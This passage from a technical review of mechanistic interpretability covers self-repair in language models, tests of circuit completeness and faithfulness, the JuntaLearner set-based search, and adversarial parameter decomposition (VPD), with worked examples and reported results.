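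To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Ablation also made late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the top answer, reduce it less.

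These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the recovery came from MLP blocks suppressing the logit less, and hardly any came from backup. Dropout can't be the only explanation, then, though it might still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network and so rewards robustness, but they didn't test this.

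The negative heads in GPT-2 small similarly lower the scores of names that earlier heads have promoted, so they lower these scores less when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the three name movers were ablated. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total recovery.

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary training text and several families of models. They found self-repair there too, but it was imperfect and noisy, and sometimes it overshot the original effect. One mechanism they identified is the rescaling of the residual stream before the final matrix. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the answer depends on the first number after the vector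 is rescaled to length 1, which is 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6, removing it should lower this number by 0.3. But removing the head leaves (3, 8), which has a length of only about 8.5, so the first number after rescaling is about 0.35 instead of 0.3. Rescaling therefore offsets about a sixth of the expected drop, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

A related effect happens without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it sometimes made the next layer write in the direction of the missing output, mostly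 in early layers, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that this may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this layer-by-layer correction, so correction and backup can't be quite the same thing.

Ablating a component may therefore have little effect even when the component matters. A backup component may have taken over, a component that suppresses the output may have started suppressing it less, or rescaling may have made up part of the difference. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to examine what later components do after the ablation, as well as the output.

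### Completeness

Wang and colleagues turned the problem of backups into a test. A circuit that includes only the name movers can reproduce the model's answers perfectly well, but it will respond differently to damage. They therefore call a circuit $C$ complete if it keeps matching the full model $N$ when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

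$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K) \,\big|$$

should be small, where $m$ is again the average gap between the names' logits.

For the output $\max(a, b)$, the circuit containing only $a$ is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ contains only $a$, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit empty, so it gives 0, while the model still has $b$ and gives 1. A circuit with both parts passes the test for every choice of $K$.

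Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads, which makes about 67 million subsets, so they tried three ways of choosing $K$. Random subsets gave low scores, as did removing a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers. The third method built up $K$ one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the score most, and produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal gap. The highest-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes, and they couldn't say what these subsets had in common.

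A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a logit gap within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. In the head-by-head search, it did about as badly as the 26-head circuit.

The same idea can test whether a part belongs in the circuit. In the maximum, $a$ looks unnecessary until $b$ is removed. So for each head in their circuit, Wang and colleagues looked for other heads to remove first that would make that head matter. Removing each head after those others changed the gap by at least 1% of its normal size.

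Many researchers, including Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, now use a version of the completeness test that takes less computation. They remove the entire circuit from the model once and measure how much the model's performance drops. This checks whether the circuit is necessary, but a circuit can pass with parts missing. For $\min(a, b)$, removing $a$ alone brings the output down to 0, so a circuit consisting only of $a$ passes even though it lacks $b$. Wang and colleagues' test would catch the omission because it includes the case where $K$ is empty. In that case, the circuit gives 0 and the full model gives 1.

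### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, so it acts like their minimum. An OR gate needs only one, so it acts like their maximum. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently. They prove that, for these idealised gates, noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates.

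Most circuit searches use noising, so they usually miss edges in OR gates. The edges of a two-edge OR gate are interchangeable, so ACDC and Edge Pruning keep only one, and edge attribution patching finds neither. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, applying $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ makes an AND gate and applying $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ makes an OR gate, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

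Their remedy is to run each search in both directions and combine the results:

- ACDC drops an edge only if the rises in KL divergence from noising and from denoising add up to less than the threshold.
- Edge attribution patching adds the gradient estimate from the normal input to the one from the counterfactual input.
- Edge Pruning trains a separate mask for each direction and averages the two, since training for both goals at once could make them interfere.

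Comparing the edges that noising and denoising find also suggests what kind of gate each edge belongs to. An edge that only noising finds is classed as AND, one that only denoising finds as OR, and one that both find as ADDER. The circuits from the two methods need about the same number of edges, or many ADDER edges are misclassified.

The experiments ran GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the task about years, and a task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". The circuits had 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal sizes, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for edge attribution patching. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With Edge Pruning and 1,000 edges on the Mary and John task, two noising circuits from different seeds differed by about 90 more edges than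 two combined circuits did. For ACDC, the gap was about 22 edges.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except with edge attribution patching, where the combined circuits were clearly better. The theory predicts little change, because a circuit with one edge from each OR gate can already be fully faithful. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mostly theoretical.

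The gates make some sense, however. On the Mary and John task, OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates joined heads with different jobs. For example, a head that recognises a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token. As expected from the labels, removing a second AND edge into the same component added little damage, but removing a second ADDER edge added a lot.

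Real components may not fit into just one group. If the output is $\min(a + b, 1)$ and both parts are 0.7, removing one lowers the output by 0.3, while restoring one after removing both raises it by 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5, only denoising finds the parts, so they count as an OR gate, but if the cutoff is 0.2, both noising and denoising find them and they count as an ADDER.

Some parts go undetected whether they are removed or restored individually. Consider an output that is 1 when at least two of three parts are active and 0 otherwise, which a network can compute as $\min(\max(a + b + c - 1,\, 0),\, 1)$. If all three are active, removing one leaves the output at 1, and if none are, restoring one leaves it at 0. Logically this is an OR of three ANDs, but the network needn't contain those ANDs as separate components that a search could find. The dormant backup in McGrath and colleagues'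 example also goes undetected in both cases. Finding parts like these requires changing more than one at a time.

### Removing a known part first

One option is to remove the parts already known to matter and see which others become important, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It ranks components by how much their ablation effects grow once a chosen primary set is removed. The dormant backup's effect rises from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant part's effect stays at 0. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 small, and Gong, Lu and colleagues also tested it on eight other models from six architecture families. But someone has to supply the primary set, and a mistake in it affects everything the method finds afterwards.

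### Searching over sets

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to do without that starting point by borrowing an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

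In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones, which the researcher pins at their normal values so that they can't compensate. If $S$ is the patched set and $W$ the set of witnesses, the effect is

$$E(S, W) = m(x) - m\big(x;\; S \leftarrow S(x'),\; W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

In McGrath and colleagues' example, removing the primary part while holding the backup at 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern with the name movers. When they patched each group of heads without witnesses, the backups had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 compared with 0.14). With witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 compared with 0.60).

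Pinning doesn't help with $\max(a, b)$, because $b$ already has its normal value of 1 and the output stays at 1. For that, $a$ and $b$ have to be in the patched set together. The paper's importance estimate, the witness-integrated set effect, therefore averages $E(S, W)$ over many choices of both sets. Trying all of them is impossible for a real model, so a procedure called JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth trying. Each attention head starts with the same adjustable score, and then training repeats three steps:

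1. Draw several sets of $k$ heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores.
2. Patch each set on the same pairs of prompts and measure how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient to make sets with larger effects more likely.

The set size $k$ shrinks during training, from 20 to 1 in GPT-2 small and from 142 to 7 in the largest model. Large sets are more likely to include both a head and its backup. A random set of 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the size used at first, contains any given pair about 2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a set of three. Later, small sets help separate the heads that matter from those that were only sampled alongside them. The final ranking adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, with a cap so that one chance draw can't dominate.

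The method was tested on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks: the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of random words, and keeping track of which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, the tests measured "kill", the share of performance lost when the circuit is removed, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. The table averages each measure over the 15 combinations of model and task, giving more weight to small circuits. The maximum score is 1.

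| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

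With one setting per model, the average gain over exact single-head patching is 0.01 or less, which is surprisingly small given how badly single-part scores can fail in principle. Interactions between heads may rarely be strong enough to change a ranking on these tasks. The gain over gradient estimates is larger. The tuned version does better still, especially on net, but it uses whichever of 24 to 76 configurations scored highest on each task and measure, so some of its lead probably comes from that selection.

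The witnesses contributed less than the sets. Pinning every eligible component lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the net score but lowered the other two. The best single setting for each of the three models pins nothing. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every score on every model compared with patching one head at a time throughout training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that patching a head and its backup together reveals much the same interaction as pinning the backup, and they cannot yet explain when pinning adds anything.

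There may be no single right set of parts to find. Matryoshka Attribution, which also learns its ranking, patches everything outside the circuit, so it searches for parts that are sufficient. JuntaLearner usually patches the circuit itself, so it searches for parts whose removal is damaging. For $\max(a, b)$, one part is sufficient, but both must be removed to disable the output. For $\min(a, b)$, both parts are needed, so removing either one disables the output. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12 of the 15 combinations, but Matryoshka Attribution was more faithful in eight.

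JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, not on the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching each of the 1,024 heads exactly took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, where exact patching takes only seconds or minutes, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they don't measure how well the method would handle the MLP blocks that did much of the repairing in McGrath and colleagues' model.

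## Splitting the weights into removable components

JuntaLearner tests attention heads in sets because some heads that matter seem irrelevant when tested individually. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces, also accounts for combinations. A piece counts as unused on an input only if researchers could remove it along with any selection of the other unused pieces without changing the output.

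The pieces themselves are also new. Unlike heads and neurons, they are learned, and unlike transcoder features, they add up to the original weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which needed a lot of memory because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, uses much smaller components and tests them by removing them at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also test removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover a complete language model.

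### Pieces of a matrix

A layer's weights form matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. VPD writes each matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, using the weights in $v_c$, and outputs the vector $u_c$ scaled by that sum. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces don't cover, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always add up exactly to the original weights. Training keeps $\Delta$ small.

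Here is a small matrix split into two pieces.

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 1.5\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the output is (3, 3), and changing any of the four weights would change it. But the second piece takes the difference between the two inputs, which is 0, so removing it has no effect. For the input (1, −1), the first piece contributes nothing. So even when every weight affects the output, a matrix can contain a piece that is exactly irrelevant to a particular input, much as line 4 is irrelevant in the sum program.

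A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and VPD looks for one in which each input needs only a few pieces. VPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism can involve several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues describe a procedure for grouping pieces into larger parameter components. They rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces one at a time.

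### Importance values, masks and losses

Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network together with the pieces to determine which ones an input needs. This network takes the activations that enter every matrix and gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the piece should not change the model's output, and a value of 1 means that the piece has to stay.

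Training tests these values by running the model with altered weights. It multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 (the piece is gone) to 1 (it is fully present). The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0.

Some values of $r_c$ are random. An optimisation procedure called the adversary sets the others, using gradient ascent to move the output as far as possible from the original model's.

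The training loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence under the adversary's masks |
| Importance | High importance values, added up over all pieces |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many tokens |
| Remainder | Large values in $\Delta$ |

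The frequency term is included because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one piece, and the importance term alone does not favour separating them. A piece that is important at $s$ tokens in a batch has a frequency penalty proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. One piece important at 100 tokens has a penalty of about 666, while two pieces important at 50 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 567, so training favours the split.

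The number of important pieces depends on the weight given to the importance term in the loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues say often needs tuning. Too much weight gives poor reconstructions, and too little leaves too many pieces active at once. As with ACDC's threshold, researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller explanation.

Based on its published dimensions, the network that assigns the importance values has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. Nobody has interpreted this network, yet any explanation of an output starts from its list of the pieces that matter. Relying on that list is acceptable only to the extent that the removal tests confirm it.

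### Removal in any combination

VPD requires that the unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, in whole or in part. Most circuit searches only test removing everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this single test can exclude pieces whose effects cancel each other.

Suppose the score for the right answer is 10, including +5 from one piece and −5 from another. Removing both leaves the score at 10, so a search that tests only their joint removal can exclude both. Removing only the first lowers the score to 5, and removing only the second raises it to 15, so VPD's rule keeps both.

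Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd decomposition to justify keeping two pieces that sum to zero. For every input in the training data, it has a component that makes the network give the right output on that input and is marked as important only there. One more component, never marked as important, makes them all sum to the original weights. Keeping only the one component that each input needs reproduces the original output perfectly, but the components are just a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works.

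The problem appears even in a network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by 3, when the training data has two inputs, 1 and 2. The lookup table splits the weight into a component of 3 for the first input, another of 3 for the second, and a leftover of −3. On the input 1, keeping only the first component gives the right output, 3. Keeping the second as well gives 6, although the table marks it as unimportant for that input, so the table fails VPD's rule. A single component of 3 that is important on both inputs passes.

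Transcoders have a milder version of this problem, known as feature splitting. A larger transcoder often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, each for a particular context. Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and found that 57% of the smaller one's features had more than one close match in the larger one. When they allowed VPD eight times as many pieces, only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match. Across four sizes, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces. The rule probably explains this, because narrow copies of the same mechanism would add up to too large an output whenever several were present together.

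### Merging explanations

The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of important pieces for input $x_1$ and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. Any piece that is only in $S_2$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so it makes no difference on $x_1$ whether that piece is present. If $f(x \mid S)$ is the output when only the pieces in $S$ remain, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

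and the same holds for $x_2$. Researchers could in principle start with single inputs, merge them into an explanation of how the model closes brackets, for example, and continue until they had explained the whole model.

Unions of slices don't generally have this property. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, the union of the slices for images A and B was wrong on A because it left out $x_3$. On image A, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 4 and cancel, so under VPD's rule the explanation of A has to include all three inputs. This makes the explanation of A larger, but the union is then correct on both images.

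Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, checked whether explanations of two prompts combine as expected. Their method decomposes only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses and leaves the rest of each matrix undivided. They applied it to the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied, using the Python prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as".

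Decomposing for both prompts together gave 77 pieces. Of these, 69 closely matched pieces from the separate decompositions: 18 matched only a numpy piece, 19 only a pandas piece, and 32 one of each. This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the merged set computes the right outputs.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing that. They found 1,638 pieces that the model uses on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, and ran the model with only those pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's output was about 0.6 on CSS, compared with at least 2 on every other language they tried. One fixed set of pieces therefore worked moderately well for a category of text.

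They also edited a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token tables. One piece was specific to the prompt "import numpy as" and another to "import pandas as". When they swapped the vectors these two pieces output, the model completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", the reverse of the usual abbreviations, and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. Training hadn't optimised the pieces for swapping, so this is better evidence about what they do than a low reconstruction loss would be. It is still a simple case of two memorised phrases, and Sharkey also co-wrote the VPD paper, so the study isn't an independent check.

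Allowing any combination of removals doesn't guarantee completeness. If either of two mechanisms can produce the answer, keeping just one satisfies the rule, and the importance term rewards dropping the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundant mechanisms could be lost this way and say the problem is also unresolved for full VPD.

### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of the weights, and left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 2.1% of the pieces in use, or 205, were important at any one token.

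The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces instead of its own weights. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
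| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means that the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) falls from 6.7% to 4.9%. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the most important pieces may leave out much of what it learned later.

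VPD also decomposes attention, which transcoders don't. The pieces usually extend across several heads. For example, many heads in the second layer attend partly to the previous token, and Bushnaq and colleagues trace much of this to one piece in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. Both are important at nearly every token. A circuit whose smallest units are heads would include the same behaviour several times.

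### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with sparse reconstructions. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with similar numbers of active parts did, under three different ways of counting those parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output, and the transcoders only to reproduce each block's output.

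When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD was no longer the most accurate. The results depended on whether the later transcoders received activations from the original model or altered activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method | Tested as in training | Tested with the other kind of input |
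|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each block. VPD therefore has the advantage that its accuracy hardly depends on the test conditions. This matters for explaining a model because a reconstruction that works in only one setup probably computes something different from the original.

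### Six pieces or 150

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the pieces fixed and search for new importance values that preserve only that prediction. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The search kept six pieces when they tested only the removal of everything else, and 150 when they also used random and adversarial masks.

| How the other pieces are masked | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
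|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two short paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by promoting pronouns. They also work for "The lady lost". By the usual tests this would be an excellent circuit, but some combination of the pieces judged irrelevant can eliminate the answer. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they don't include whatever keeps other pathways from producing a different word.

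Bushnaq and colleagues think a large share of published circuits have the same problem, because the searches that found them never used an adversary. Their second example supports this with a test on the complete model, which predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When they removed the pieces of the second layer's attention output that their larger circuit had identified, the full model's probability fell to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the circuit should therefore cause a similar drop. The probability instead stayed near 1 when all the unimportant pieces were also removed, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks.

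The larger circuits have their own problems. Both circuits for "her" are much more confident than the model, because the search rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than a match with the model's output. A circuit of 150 pieces is also hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only the main paths, which were nearly the same as those in the six-piece circuit.

### How much damage an adversary can do

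At a typical token, about 9,800 of the pieces in use are unimportant. There are roughly $2^{9,800}$ ways to remove some of them completely, and more with partial removals, which is too many to test. The evidence for VPD's claim that any combination can be removed safely therefore depends on how hard the adversary searches, and the published decomposition fails against a persistent adversary.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
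|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary's way of removing "unimportant" pieces makes the model far worse than that.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. When a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, the unused ones still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a score, in equal numbers, so that their total effect is zero. An adversary that removes the 500 negative ones raises the score by 5, so under a strict version of the rule, all 1,000 would count as important. These mechanisms cancel as the earlier pair did, but they are so numerous and so small that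 keeping them all would make the explanation useless.

They suggest a more practical standard, that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the removals someone might really make. For example, a researcher who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the pieces used in biology texts. That choice is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, only that text would be affected.

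This seems right as an argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't do much to excuse a divergence of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues had already made the adversary use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, to prevent it from exploiting noise on individual texts. Damage that appears on so many texts at once looks more like a systematic flaw. Applying those settings to new texts would help settle the question, because they would do damage there too if the flaw were systematic, but mostly wouldn't if they were fitted to noise. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

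Under the practical standard, whether a piece is unimportant, and so what the exclusion rule claims, depends partly on what researchers plan to do with the decomposition. For merging explanations, at least, the relevant combinations are known, because a merged explanation adds only pieces that are important on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear how many explanations researchers could safely merge. They suggest directing the adversary towards these combinations, and until someone does, the results can't establish that number.

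### Other limits

In a discussion of the LessWrong announcement, *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that VPD seems to depend on each component affecting only a small share of tokens. Someone replied that the two components for attending to the previous token are important almost everywhere, but conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The importance and frequency terms can't help in that case, because there is no input on which training can leave out one circuit and keep another.

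Removing weights also involves an implicit choice of replacement value, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline for the activations. Setting a piece's mask to 0 is a form of zero ablation, so it also removes anything constant that later layers depend on. In the bracket example, removing one attention output piece in the last layer destroyed the prediction, and they think this is because the piece helps set the usual size of the activations. A high importance value may therefore mean only that the rest of the network is tuned to work with that piece present.

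VPD finds somewhat different pieces each time it is run. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from different random starting points and matched each piece's input and output vectors with the most similar ones from another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces and 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the final output did no better than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical methods, counts it as a failure when several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. If VPD's decompositions are incompatible in this sense, an importance of 0 excludes a piece from one description of the network, but another description may have no corresponding piece.

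## Testing a proposed circuit

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits would fail adversarial tests. Even in other tests, a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then retested three published circuits under different setups.

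### One circuit, several scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary and John task preserved 87% of the gap between the two names' logits. They left the output of each head in the circuit unchanged at the tokens where they thought that head mattered. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over sentences such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", in which no name occurs twice. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure and got different scores for the same circuit.

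| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the values on edges instead of whole heads' outputs | Much higher |
| Use values from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower (clearly so only for whole heads) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

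The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by keeping or replacing whole heads. Keeping whole heads preserves every connection between them, including those the circuit omits. When Miller and colleagues removed these extra connections, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did. The omitted connections presumably reduce that lead on balance. This result is awkward because testing the edges at the specified tokens most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

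The choice of replacement value strongly affected the results for a circuit from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues. The language model Pythia-2.8B uses this circuit to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything in the model with averages gave an accuracy of roughly 33%, the same as guessing. When the replacement values came from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacements promoted a wrong answer.

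Which circuit counts as correct can depend on the values used to replace an edge's original value. In the small transformer that Tracr compiled to compute the fraction of x's in a list, one edge carries only the tokens' positions. These are the same for every list, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another list changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched using values from other lists, so their search methods seemed to miss it. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits to match the replacement values used in the searches, and adapted two of the three methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

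Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all. Mean ablation is better for finding how the model picks between two names once it is going to produce one.

These scores date from 2024, and later work hasn't settled on a single correct setup. The MIB benchmark tests every method in the same way, so its scores are comparable, but this doesn't show that its setup is right. There is some evidence that comparisons within one setup are more dependable than the scores themselves. When Li and Subramani repeated their 2026 zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, their main conclusions held.

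### What an average can hide

The table shows an invented circuit that matches the full model perfectly on average.

| Sentence | Gap in the full model | Gap in the circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 180% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −25% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 200% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 | 135% |

Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit is off by at least 4 logits on four of the five sentences and picks the wrong name on the third. Averaging the percentages gives 135%, mainly because of the fifth sentence, where the full model's gap is so small that an error of 1 logit adds 200 percentage points.

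Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", with the repeated name first, than on those that begin "When Mary and John". Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little across inputs, and that researchers should report the worst cases as well as the average.

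### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore designed five statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They reject each test's null hypothesis only if, were it true, results at least as extreme as theirs would have a probability below 5%.

The tests covered the two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Two of these four are GPT-2 small's circuits for the names and years tasks. The other two come from small transformers without MLP blocks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

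| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the null is | Passed, of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60% of inputs | Kept | None |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Kept | Induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than 90% of randomly added edges | Kept | Induction, perhaps docstring |
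| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected | All four, up to a certain size of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected | Three or four, depending on the comparison |

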